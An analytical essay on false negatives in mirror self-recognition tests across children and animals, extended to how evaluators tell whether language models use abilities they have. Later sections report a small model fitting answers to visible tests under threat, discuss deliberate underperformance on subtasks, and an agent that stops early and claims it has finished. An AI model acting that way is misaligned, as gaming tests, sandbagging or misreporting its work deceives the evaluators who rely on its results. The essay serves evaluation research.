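Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the doll-cleaning test. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* (2018) cites the 1996 experiment for its rule that infants must look at their reflections before the test, but uses the classic procedure with red paint on the cheek. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (2025), infants get a blue dot on the nose, and only touches count. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* (2022), the experimenter points to the reflection and asks "Who is that?", and a child can pass by saying its name or a word such as "me". This seems a good alternative for children who can talk but don't care about marks. Researchers who use it could also estimate the mark test's false negatives by counting the children who name themselves but never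 touch the mark.

Failure to notice the mark is the least likely explanation for the behaviour of the nine children in Munich. They may have been indifferent to the mark, unsure what to do or waiting for permission, and some may have obeyed without recognising themselves. The experiment does not show that indifference is more likely than uncertainty. Asendorpf and colleagues had reason to doubt that every child who recognises itself will clean its face unprompted, but they did not find out why some children don't.

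In Vanuatu, few children pass before the age of two. A later start to mirror self-recognition fits this result better than lack of motivation, which is probably not the main reason. The Kenyan results are harder to explain by a later start, because some of the children who failed were as old as six. It is still a serious possibility that those children were waiting for permission. An experimenter could test this by telling some children only that they may touch their faces, and asking others to help clean their faces.

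## Do animals pass when the mark gives them a reason to act?

Researchers cannot ask an elephant to help clean a face, so if they suspect that an animal recognises itself but does not care about a spot of paint, they have to give it another reason to act. Most have tried to do this by changing the mark. If an animal ignores paint only because it does not care about it, it should respond to a mark that matters to it, such as food or a parasite. If it still fails, indifference is a much less likely explanation.

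### The elephants that ignored the paint

Researchers have often suggested, without testing it, that animals fail the mark test because they don't care about the mark. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, put a mirror almost two and a half metres square in a yard used by three female elephants at the Bronx Zoo. An earlier study had found no self-recognition in two elephants, but its mirror was small and beyond the reach of their trunks. Keepers painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross, in nearly identical face paint, on the other. An elephant that could feel or smell the paint should have touched both crosses.

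An elephant called Happy touched the marked side of her head 12 times, always at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, and never touched the invisible cross. The other two elephants, Maxine and Patty, touched neither mark. Plotnik and colleagues suggested that a small paint mark "may be trivial to them", since elephants are used to being muddy.

This explanation fits the elephants' other behaviour. All three went on examining themselves at the mirror, and Maxine once used her trunk to pull her ear towards it. Happy also ignored the mark when the keepers painted her again, although she had presumably not forgotten how to recognise herself. But the researchers offered the explanation after they saw the result, and they did not then try a mark that an elephant would want to remove. Even Happy's pass is less secure than 12 touches to none suggests, because an elephant that starts rubbing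 a spot may simply keep rubbing it.

### Do animals care about paint?

Rhesus monkeys almost always fail the mark test. Roberts (2011), in *An Analysis of Behavior Directed toward Foreign Marks on the Body*, compared how 12 young rhesus monkeys responded to different marks they could see without a mirror. She filmed each monkey for half an hour, marked its forearm in full view, and filmed it for another half hour. On different days she used black finger paint, a shaved patch, a paper sticker and a dab of peanut butter. On the first day she only rubbed the arm, to see whether the handling made a difference.

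Peanut butter was the only mark that the monkeys clearly touched more often than the rest of their bodies. Roberts concluded that the paint in ordinary mark tests may not interest rhesus monkeys enough to make them respond, even if they recognise themselves. But this comparison may understate their interest in the paint, which covered only about an inch of forearm. A patch that small could attract plenty of attention and still get fewer touches than the rest of the body. Eleven of the 12 monkeys touched the paint at least once, whereas only one touched the arm that Roberts had merely rubbed. The monkeys could also smell and feel the peanut butter, so a mirror test that used it would have to rule out those cues.

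Other species differ in how they treat marks they can see directly. Roberts describes a 2001 experiment in which Hauser and colleagues dyed an arm and the head tuft of small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins. The tamarins responded to neither mark, though they could see the one on the arm without a mirror, so their failure at the mirror test is little evidence about whether they recognise themselves.

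The wild baboons in *Wild recognition* were much more interested in their marks. When the experimenter moved a laser dot slowly over a baboon's hand or foot, the baboon touched it in 64% of 123 tests. When the dot was on the cheek or ear of a baboon looking into a mirror, the baboon touched it in one of 135 tests, no better than the one of 103 without a mirror. Indifference to the dots could hardly explain such a large gap. But half of the mirror tests involved baboons that had spent 15 minutes or less at the mirror, compared with ten days for Gallup's chimpanzees. The researchers also did not check how well a baboon could see the dot in the reflection. The baboons may have needed more time with the mirror, or a brighter dot.

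### A mark that looks like a parasite

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, injected a dot of coloured plastic just under the skin of each wrasse's throat. A wrasse can see its throat only by swimming upwards in front of a mirror, and it can try to remove the dot by scraping its throat on a surface in the tank. A brown dot looks like the parasites that wrasse eat, but a blue or green one does not. The researchers watched the fish for two hours in each condition.

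| Mark on the throat | What the fish could see | Fish tested | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mirror | 8 | 0 |
| Brown | No mirror | 14 | 0 |
| Brown | Mirror | 14 | 14 |
| Blue or green | Mirror | 6 | 0 |
| Brown | Mirror, for the first time | 9 | 5 |
| Brown | Another fish with a brown mark | 6 | 0 |

The same six fish received blue, green and brown marks, in different orders, and scraped only at the brown ones. A researcher who had used only blue would have concluded that none of the six recognised itself. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues count 37 passes among 38 fish that had a brown mark and a mirror covering a whole side of the tank. They count five fish each for blue and green, while the original paper counts six, but in both accounts none scraped at those marks.

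This resembles what happened with the nine children in Munich, whose response changed within minutes although their ability presumably did not. The blue and green marks may have failed for a reason other than indifference, though. Fish with these marks turned their throats towards the mirror no more than unmarked fish, so they may never have looked closely enough to notice the marks.

The colours show that the meaning of a mark affects whether a wrasse responds, but not that the wrasse recognises itself. Gallup told Hakai Magazine, in *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that wrasse have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with marks like these. A wrasse might mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite, and National Geographic quotes Gallup's suggestion that it scrapes its own throat to alert the other fish. Such a wrasse would also respond to brown marks and ignore blue ones.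 A mark that matters to an animal therefore makes a false negative less likely but can make a false positive more likely. Similarly, a child asked to clean its face might obey without recognising itself.

Kohda and colleagues tested whether scraping is a signal to other fish by letting marked wrasse see each other through glass. If it were, seeing a neighbour with a brown spot on its throat should have prompted scraping, but none of the six fish scraped. A neighbour may not have shown its throat as often as a reflection does, since a reflection turns upwards whenever the fish does. They also checked whether the fish could feel the mark. When they injected it about three millimetres deep, fish scraped just as often without a mirror as with one. Fish with the usual shallow mark never scraped without a mirror, so the shallow mark probably did not itch.

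The fish that had never seen a mirror are harder for Kohda and colleagues to explain. An animal should need some time to learn what a mirror shows, yet five of these nine fish scraped within two hours. They scraped about a fifth as often as the experienced fish and tended to start later. Perhaps they learnt quickly, but the researchers admit that sceptics will take the result as evidence that scraping does not require self-recognition. They add that Gallup watched his inexperienced chimpanzees for only half an hour, so nobody knows whether a chimpanzee would do the same in two hours.

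The best evidence against Gallup's view comes from experiments with photographs. According to the review by Kohda and colleagues, wrasse that had passed the mirror test attacked photographs of unfamiliar fish but not photographs of themselves. When the researchers then digitally combined the heads and bodies of different fish, the wrasse attacked pictures with a stranger's face but not those with their own, regardless of the body.

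In another test, the researchers painted a brown mark on the throat of a fish in a photograph and showed it to a wrasse that had no mark. Wrasse with experience of mirrors scraped their own throats when the photograph showed themselves, but not when it showed a stranger. If they scraped out of habit whenever they saw a parasite on another fish, both photographs should have made them do it. Nor could they have been matching the image's movements to their own, because a photograph does not move. They may have learnt at the mirror to connect that face with their own throats, but this is already close to recognising themselves.

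The photographs make it likely that wrasse recognise themselves in at least this limited sense. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one group of researchers, and Gallup and his colleague James Anderson have asked for other laboratories to confirm it.

### Chocolate on the forehead

Marmosets, small South American monkeys, show what can happen when an animal has a motive but apparently no self-recognition. Judith Burkart and Adolf Heschl gave their marmosets a series of mirror tasks, and the monkeys learnt to use a reflection to find hidden food. The researchers then discreetly spread chocolate cream on the monkeys' foreheads. Burkart writes in *The Theory of Mind Abilities in Marmoset Monkeys* that the animals' motivation changed "dramatically".

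The marmosets still failed. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* reports that they did not use the mirror to explore the chocolate mark, but tried to eat it off the reflection. They had noticed the mark and wanted it. Their behavior was much like the mirror-wiping that Asendorpf and colleagues expected from a child who did not understand its reflection.

Attractive food could also cause this mistake. A monkey that sees chocolate straight ahead may reach for the glass on impulse, even if it could have worked out where the chocolate really was. But these marmosets had already learnt to look in a mirror and then reach for food somewhere else, so they could resist that impulse at least sometimes. In *The Use and Understanding of Mirrors in the Common Marmoset Callithrix jacchus*, Heschl treated the contrast between the two tasks as the puzzle for his next experiments to explain.

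Kohda and colleagues, who think that most animals' failures should be re-examined, raise doubts about this result in their review. The marmosets had not practised eating chocolate off parts of their bodies that they could see, and it is odd that a monkey would try to eat from a stranger's head without fear of attack. They still accept that the behaviour probably indicates that marmosets do not recognise their own faces. This weakens their argument elsewhere in the review that animals such as pigs, parrots and sea lions, which fail the mark test but can use mirrors to get information, probably recognise themselves. Marmosets can also use a mirror to find food, but apparently do not recognise themselves.

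### Rhesus monkeys with head implants

Two monkeys that failed the mark test may have recognised themselves when the change to their bodies was much larger. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) describes five rhesus monkeys that had implants fixed to their heads for brain recordings. After noticing that two of them used mirrors to groom the skin around their implants, the researchers gave those two the standard mark test. Both ignored the dye on their faces. If the two monkeys did recognise themselves, the standard test gave two false negatives.

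The researchers then filmed all five monkeys for five hours with a small mirror and five hours with the same mirror covered in black plastic. They filmed before anyone cleaned the implants, so that the cleaning would not prompt the monkeys to touch them. The monkeys touched the area around the implant and their genitals nearly ten times as often when the mirror was uncovered. With a larger mirror, the monkeys made some threats and other social gestures at first, but these almost disappeared after the first session.

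The covered mirror is a useful control because the monkeys could feel their implants equally well in both conditions. But the tenfold difference probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers appear to have counted only touches made while a monkey faced the mirror or its cover, and the monkeys looked at the cover much less. Counting every touch, wherever the monkey was looking, would have been better.

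An implant also differs from a mark because a monkey can feel it. Gallup and Anderson, and separately the primatologist Frans de Waal, object that feeling something on the head while seeing it in the mirror may help an animal learn to connect the feeling with the reflection, without recognising itself. This doesn't easily explain why all five monkeys also used the mirror to inspect their genitals. The researchers first saw this in a monkey that was temporarily without his implant because of a risk of infection. He kept using the mirror, but began to inspect his genitals instead of the top of his head. Still, the implant may have helped the monkeys learn about mirrors as well as giving them a reason to look.

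Rajala and colleagues suggest that the monkeys either developed the ability after the operation or already had it but had not been interested in looking at themselves. The researchers never saw monkeys without implants use the mirrors in this way, and two monkeys watched the day after surgery tried to pull off their new implants while looking at their reflections. Such a quick change makes it more likely that they already had the ability, since they had grown up with mirrors. But the researchers did not film monkeys without implants under the same conditions. A better experiment would be to film each monkey before and after the operation and count how often it used the mirror to examine parts of its body other than the head.

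### Gorillas that avoid looking

Rajala and colleagues also mention that their monkeys may have been avoiding eye contact with the reflection. An animal that looks away may never see the mark, so it may fail to respond even to one it would want to remove, such as a parasite.

A common explanation for gorillas' failures in the mirror test is that they generally do not gaze at each other's faces. Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed, and Kohda and colleagues repeat the suggestion that she had never learnt to avoid looking. This is plausible, but her upbringing differed from that of other gorillas in many ways, and human company may also have taught her about mirrors.

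*Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* reviews 21 studies, 15 of which used a mark test on between one and six animals. In one of them, two of four gorillas passed. In another, four gorillas had five hours a day with a mirror for 16 days. They then ignored marks on their faces but took an interest in marks on their wrists, so they were unlikely to be indifferent to marks in general. To tell whether they failed to recognise themselves or failed to look, the experimenter would need to record where they were looking.

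Changing the mirror may help more than changing the mark. In *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021) gave 47 chimpanzees in six German zoos two one-hour sessions with a large fixed mirror and then two with small hand mirrors. A small mirror doesn't show the whole body, so the reflection may look less like a rival. Chimpanzees can also carry a small mirror away from the others and tilt it. They spent more time using the hand mirrors than the large one to examine parts of their bodies that are otherwise hard to see.

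All of the chimpanzees had the large mirror first, so practice could explain some of the gain. However, their interest fell from the first session to the second with each kind of mirror, whereas practice alone should have made it rise. The hand mirrors may have worked because they were easier to use or more fun, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, some chimpanzees that show nothing at a large mirror may be able to show more with a small one.

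### How many of the failures are real?

Kohda and colleagues argue that many failures are false negatives, and that researchers should repeat most mark tests with marks that matter to the species. They also find it hard to see why a small fish should have a kind of self-awareness that most mammals and birds lack, so they propose that all of these animals inherited it from a common ancestor. But they accept that the ability could have evolved several times, in which case a wrasse's success would be no reason to expect the same ability in a pig.

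Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, hold that only humans and some great apes have provided clear, consistent and convincing evidence of self-recognition. This claim is about what researchers have demonstrated, so many other species could have the ability without contradicting it. Concluding that they lack it requires assuming that they would have shown it in the tests they took. That assumption is reasonable for the marmosets, which clearly wanted the chocolate, and fairly reasonable for the baboons, but much weaker for elephants and for tamarins that ignored dye on their own arms. *Mark Tests for mirror self-recognition in capuchin monkeys* reports that capuchins did not pass a final mirror test even after training with rewards for touching marks, which is some evidence that they lack the ability.

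Kohda and colleagues are right that failing the test with a meaningless mark is weak evidence of inability, but the wrasse results do not show that most such failures are false negatives. Researchers have tried marks that matter to the animal on only a few species, with differing results, so we cannot reliably estimate what share of all failures would become passes.

Small samples make passes uncertain too. In 2008, two of five magpies passed with coloured marks on their throats. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a very similar procedure, the magpies preened and scratched at the marks mostly in front of a plain board, where they could not see themselves. The birds in the first study may have felt the marks or touched them by chance. In 2019 another group reported passes by Indian house crows, but in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (Parishar,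 Mohapatra and Iyengar, 2021), none of the five house crows marked with stickers passed.

Five crows are too few to overturn the earlier result. Suppose house crows recognise themselves and 30% of them would pass, a typical rate for the species with the best evidence of self-recognition. The chance that all five would fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With three animals, as in the elephant study, it is about 34%.

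Testing the same animal many times brings the opposite risk, because each test is another chance to touch the mark by accident. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, showed a mirror to four whales and gave mark tests to the two that seemed to examine themselves in it. One whale passed a single test in a series. As with Happy, she may have recognised herself throughout and lost interest in the mark, or she may have passed by accident. Testing more whales would help to decide between these explanations, as would using a mark that a whale has some reason to keep caring about.

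## Can a language model have an ability and not use it?

An experimenter can work out what matters to a cleaner wrasse by watching what it eats. Evaluators have no such starting point with a large language model, a program that has learnt from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and users steer it with a prompt, the text they type in. Together, the training and the prompt dispose a model to attempt a task or decline it, to check its work or hurry, and to carry on or stop early. Evaluators have to judge this disposition, or motivation, by the model's behaviour. They can also ask the model to describe its motivation, but they then have to check whether the description predicts its behaviour.

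### What it means for a model to try

Many philosophers have held that a person who would succeed at something if they tried has the ability to do it. In this sense, a sleeping pianist can play the piano. On the same view, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt or set of tools. If it fails without trying, the failure is not evidence that it lacks the capability. An evaluator can discard such failures and measure how often the model succeeds in the remaining cases.

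To tell whether a model is trying, the evaluator can change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a user asks for 46 + 27 and the model answers 73. If it was adding, it should give a different answer to 47 + 27 and the same answer to "46 plus 27". A model told to say 73 whatever the question would also get 46 + 27 right without trying to add, but it would still say 73 for 47 + 27.

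This view helps explain some common methods. When developers train a model to refuse requests for hate speech, it attempts to write hate speech less often, but it may succeed as well as before if a cleverly worded prompt gets past the refusal. A few solved examples in a prompt can lead a model to attempt the intended task rather than a different one. Asking it to reason step by step instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

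The test for trying is hardest to apply to failures, where it matters most. If a model's wrong answer to a sum changes when the numbers change but not when the wording does, the model counts as having tried, but it may have been careless or may have done its best. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change of wording changes the task, so the evaluator cannot make an irrelevant change. If a model attempts only three questions in a hundred and gets all three right, the evaluator still does not know whether it could have answered the other 97.

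The definition also counts a model as either trying or not trying, but a model can use only part of its ability, so evaluators need to measure how much it uses.

### Building towers from blocks

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a measure. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. A model wrote an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and the program returned the result.

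The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The model's instructions warned of these errors and allowed any number of measurements.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
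| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | The three above, and building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

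The researchers estimated each model's ability from its results on the separate subtasks. For Information Gathering, they went through these steps.

1. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, with no other task to do, and recorded its errors over many attempts.
2. They took the true heights of the blocks from a run of the full task and added errors drawn at random from those records.
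3. They picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest and noted the true height of a tower built from them.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average, which is the height the model should reach if it measures as well during the full task as it does when measuring is the whole task.

They then compared this figure with what the model achieved and with what it would have achieved by choosing at random:

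GD = (achieved − random) / (best possible at that ability − random)

A score of 1 means the model fully used its ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one run of Cognitive Effort, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm high. Making two towers from three blocks leaves one block alone, and with these heights that block is always the lower tower, whose height is the score. A model scores 9.35 if it leaves the tallest block alone, and 7.91 or 6.39 if it leaves one of the others. A random choice scores 7.88 on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed every arrangement twice, apparently by mistake, and picked the best one.

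Suppose a less reliable model's subtask results imply that it should find the best arrangement 70% of the time and the second best otherwise, for an average of 8.92. In the full task, it finds the best arrangement only half the time and averages 8.63.

GD = (8.63 − 7.88) / (8.92 − 7.88) ≈ 0.72

If we compared this model with a perfect player, who always scores 9.35, it would get only 0.51. This lower figure would reflect errors the model makes even when it uses all its ability.

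### How much ability the models left unused

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. The models did worst on tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task.

In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block was taller than 10 cm, so at least three readings were too high. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed "for now". It then built towers that were not the best possible.

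A model can take fewer measurements and still do the task well. In an Information Gathering run, the same model measured all four blocks once, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the tallest possible tower. The formula does not penalise measuring less in this way, because it depends on the height of the tower and not on the number of measurements.

Goal-directedness scores also differ from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well during the full task as when they only had to build.

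The length of the conversation did not fully explain the gap. Models can get worse as a conversation grows longer, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task.

The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation directly, by telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter, "so why bother". On Information Gathering, the first prompt improved its performance and the second made it worse, especially with five blocks. Everitt and colleagues report that even the encouraged model performed far below its full ability. This is hard to reconcile with their main result, in which the same model was so close to fully goal-directed on this task that they could not be sure it fell short at all. The encouraging prompt seems to have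 helped, but it is unclear how much ability the model had been leaving unused.

### When the score could mislead

The formula estimates a model's ability from its performance on the subtasks, where it may also hold back. A model that was equally careless in the subtasks and the full task would therefore get a perfect score. In one attempt to estimate a block's height, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and answered 9.26 cm, when the true height was 9.46 cm. An average of three readings would typically be off by about 0.55 cm, and an average of 30 by about 0.17 cm. The model could have taken 30 readings, so taking only three reflects how carefully it chose to work rather than how accurate it could be.

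Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. Their results support this, because otherwise most models would not have done better on the subtasks. But the results show only that the models held back more on the long tasks, and the models may have held back on the subtasks too. A model that deliberately underperformed on the subtasks would look more goal-directed than it was.

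The measure also assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, a poor result shows bad planning rather than low motivation. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Even so, a model that knows it should measure the blocks may not know how much accuracy matters. In the subtask, the model is told explicitly to find a block's true height, whereas in the full task it must decide how carefully to measure. As with the children in Munich, the models may therefore have done better on the subtasks because they were more motivated or because they knew what was wanted. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark is useful because it suggests that, in that run at least, the model had the information and did not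 act on it.

A model may also be pursuing other goals. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 30 times. A low score then shows that the model did not use its full ability on the goal in the prompt, but it may have been doing what it was trained to do.

Everitt and colleagues tested models only with blocks, and they recommend using hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property. However, several models were fully goal-directed only on Cognitive Effort, so a perfect score on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. Reasoning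 models have since become standard, so the 2025 scores may be a poor guide to how much ability current models leave unused.

### Looking for the goal inside a model

Evaluators who can inspect a model's internals have another way to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal, one step at a time. They showed it the whole grid.

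The model mostly passed the kind of test for trying described above. It did about as well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as expected if it was trying but had limited ability.

An irrelevant object had more influence. In some grids, the model had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. About half of wrong moves might lead towards the key by chance, so the attraction is weaker than that figure suggests. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It seems to have been able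 to ignore the keys, but it did not always do so.

The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes produced a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. If a model makes the right move for a mistaken map, it has misread the grid but is still pursuing the goal. If the map is correct but the move is wrong, the cause must be something else, perhaps planning or distraction. An experimenter who could do the same with a toddler would know whether it recognised its reflection, regardless of how it responded to the rouge.

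This is promising, but the evidence comes from one fairly small model and one simple task. A probe can also find information that a model contains but does not use. Arghal and colleagues chose grids that the model could see in full partly because language models, including the most advanced ones, did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Those models often retraced their steps, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether the models lacked the ability or were failing to pursue the goal.

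### Do reports of motivation predict anything?

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on 1,305 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, each model rated its motivation for a task out of 100, carried out the task, and chose between pairs of tasks. GPT-4o then graded all the answers, including its own, for quality, effort and five other features.

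The ratings were fairly consistent. When the researchers asked for the same rating twice, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.88, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models also tended to choose the tasks for which they had reported more motivation. Their graded performance had a correlation of 0.33 with ratings given before the task and 0.41 with ratings given afterwards. Differences in reported motivation therefore account for roughly 11 to 17% of the variation in performance.

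Nahum and colleagues see this as a sign that motivation organises what models do, as it does in people, but a model's rating may only be a forecast of how well it will do. Reported motivation correlated at 0.78 with how much mastery the models said they had. Some of the tasks were impossible for any language model, such as physical actions, and the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), far too few to count to a billion. If a model reports little motivation for such a task and then fails, its low motivation did not cause the failure. The higher correlation after the task is even less surprising, because the model's input then included its own answer.

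The researchers got better evidence by changing the prompt while keeping the task the same. They wrote ten short prefixes. Eight were meant to motivate the model, for example with money, encouragement, guilt or punishment, and the other two described the task as meaningless or futile. They then offered models a choice between two tasks, one with a prefix. The table shows how often each model chose the task with the prefix. The first column is a check in which neither task had a prefix, so it should be close to 50%.

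| Model | No prefix | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 71% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50% | 84% | 76% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 88% | 79% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 95% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% | 68% | 63% | 2% |

All five models favoured the task with a reward and avoided the one described as futile, but they differed on the task with a threat of punishment. Two chose it about three-quarters of the time, while GPT-4o chose it slightly less often than the alternative. This is understandable, since a threat can be a reason to do a task or to avoid it.

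When the models had to carry out a single task instead of choosing one, both demotivating prefixes reliably reduced their effort, overall performance and answer length. Some motivating prefixes improved the work of some models, with larger gains in effort than in overall performance. Of these prefixes, the threat of losing money had the most consistent effect, and it had a larger effect than the promise of a reward on every model except Llama.

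The demotivating prefixes give the clearest evidence that a model can have an ability and not use it. A sentence or two at the start of a prompt cannot remove an ability, so the models must have been able to do better than they did. But motivation may not be the right word for what changed. The futility prefix ended with the words "no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could reasonably take as a request for less work.

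The motivating prefixes are more relevant to evaluators, who want to know how much ability a model leaves unused under an ordinary prompt. Their uneven results suggest either that little ability was left unused, at least on short tasks, or that a general appeal is a poor way to bring it out. Everitt and colleagues found more unused ability, but in longer tasks where the model had to decide how thoroughly to work.

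### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

Users were trying to motivate chatbots before anyone had properly tested whether it worked. The blogger minimaxir (2024) recalls that in March 2023, adding "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions helped get it to follow a long list of rules. He later published a demonstration in which the model behaved consistently only after he offered it a tip. When readers of the technology forum Hacker News argued about it, one objected that there was no way to quantify whether tipping worked. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues claimed that adding emotional phrases to a prompt, a method known as EmotionPrompt, could improve a model's performance.

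Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) report a good controlled test of tipping in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, copying distorted text and counting the zeros in a table. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than those in the two studies of motivation above. In some prompts they promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and in others they stated that there was no payment. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt.

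The models got 68.6% of answers right with the bonus and 68.1% without it. When the researchers also told them to act as human participants, they got 68.6% right with or without the bonus. A few of the published p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and standard errors agree with the raw averages. The standard errors are small enough that an average gain of more than about two percentage points is unlikely.

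Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no "effort margin", meaning that they always exert as much effort as their design allows. The experiment does not show this, because it left little room for extra effort to improve the results. Every prompt, with or without a bonus, asked the model to be as accurate as possible, and the researchers set models with adjustable reasoning to a high level. On four of the eight tasks, the models were already right at least 90% of the time. On some of the others, such as counting zeros, they probably lacked the ability to do better.

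The conclusion also conflicts with how these models work. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, but it can write more or fewer tokens before it answers, and it can measure a block once or ten times. The models in the block experiment clearly varied in how much they did. Belotti and colleagues do show that the promise of a small bonus doesn't make recent models more accurate on short, well-defined tasks when the prompt already asks for accuracy.

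Emotional appeals do not seem to be much more effective. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy usually changed very little in the three models they tested, although it varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid", made only a modest further difference, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by a model.

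The same researchers got more reliable gains by training a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. This suggests that a fixed phrase can help on some questions and hurt on others, so its effects roughly cancel out. But the emotion itself may not be causing the gains. A program that chose among six neutral wordings of the question might do just as well, and testing one would be a useful comparison.

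Two smaller studies are more favourable to emotional prompts. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that joy and encouragement tended to raise accuracy, but it tested only one kind of model. The positive prompts also made the model more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). An evaluator who used encouragement to bring out an ability might therefore get more agreeable answers rather than more correct ones.

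*Under Pressure* (2026) found larger effects in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model. The model passed all the visible tests in 9 of 20 runs after a threat, 10 of 20 after a prompt about approval, and 1 of 20 after a calm prompt. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance if the runs were independent. But the runs covered only four tasks, so a prompt that happened to suit one or two of them could account for much of the difference. Models of this size are also far weaker than the ones evaluators worry about.

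In the same study, when the prompt put the model under pressure, 11 of 20 runs contained language associated with shortcuts, and three showed signs that the model had fitted its answer to the visible tests without solving the general problem. A threat can give a model a reason to pass the test without giving it a reason to do the task properly. Evaluators who raise the stakes to avoid false negatives therefore also need hidden tests to guard against false positives.

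### Stopping before the work is done

Long tasks allow a more direct check of whether a model uses an ability it has. Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) to correct 200 similar records, and it corrects 60, then says it has finished. It has shown that it can correct such records, so it is unlikely to have stopped because it could not correct the next one.

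*Push Your Agent* (2026) studies this kind of failure by giving agents a numerical target and checking externally whether they reach it. It concludes that large targets are still hard even for stronger commercial agents. These products change often and contain hidden instructions and memory systems, so the result does not show that the underlying models lack persistence. In some tasks, an agent could also miss the target because it was poor at programming or could not navigate the files.

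*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the models it studied did not consistently keep pursuing a goal in the text they wrote immediately after an obstacle. The study was too short to show whether they returned to the unfinished task later, and larger models may behave differently.

An agent may also stop early because it has lost count, and keeping count over thousands of steps is itself an ability. An evaluator could test for this by telling the agent how many records remain, without asking it to continue. If the agent finishes the job, it had probably lost count. If it still stops, and continues only when the evaluator asks it to, a lack of motivation is a more plausible explanation.

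## What happens when AI models are given a mirror test?

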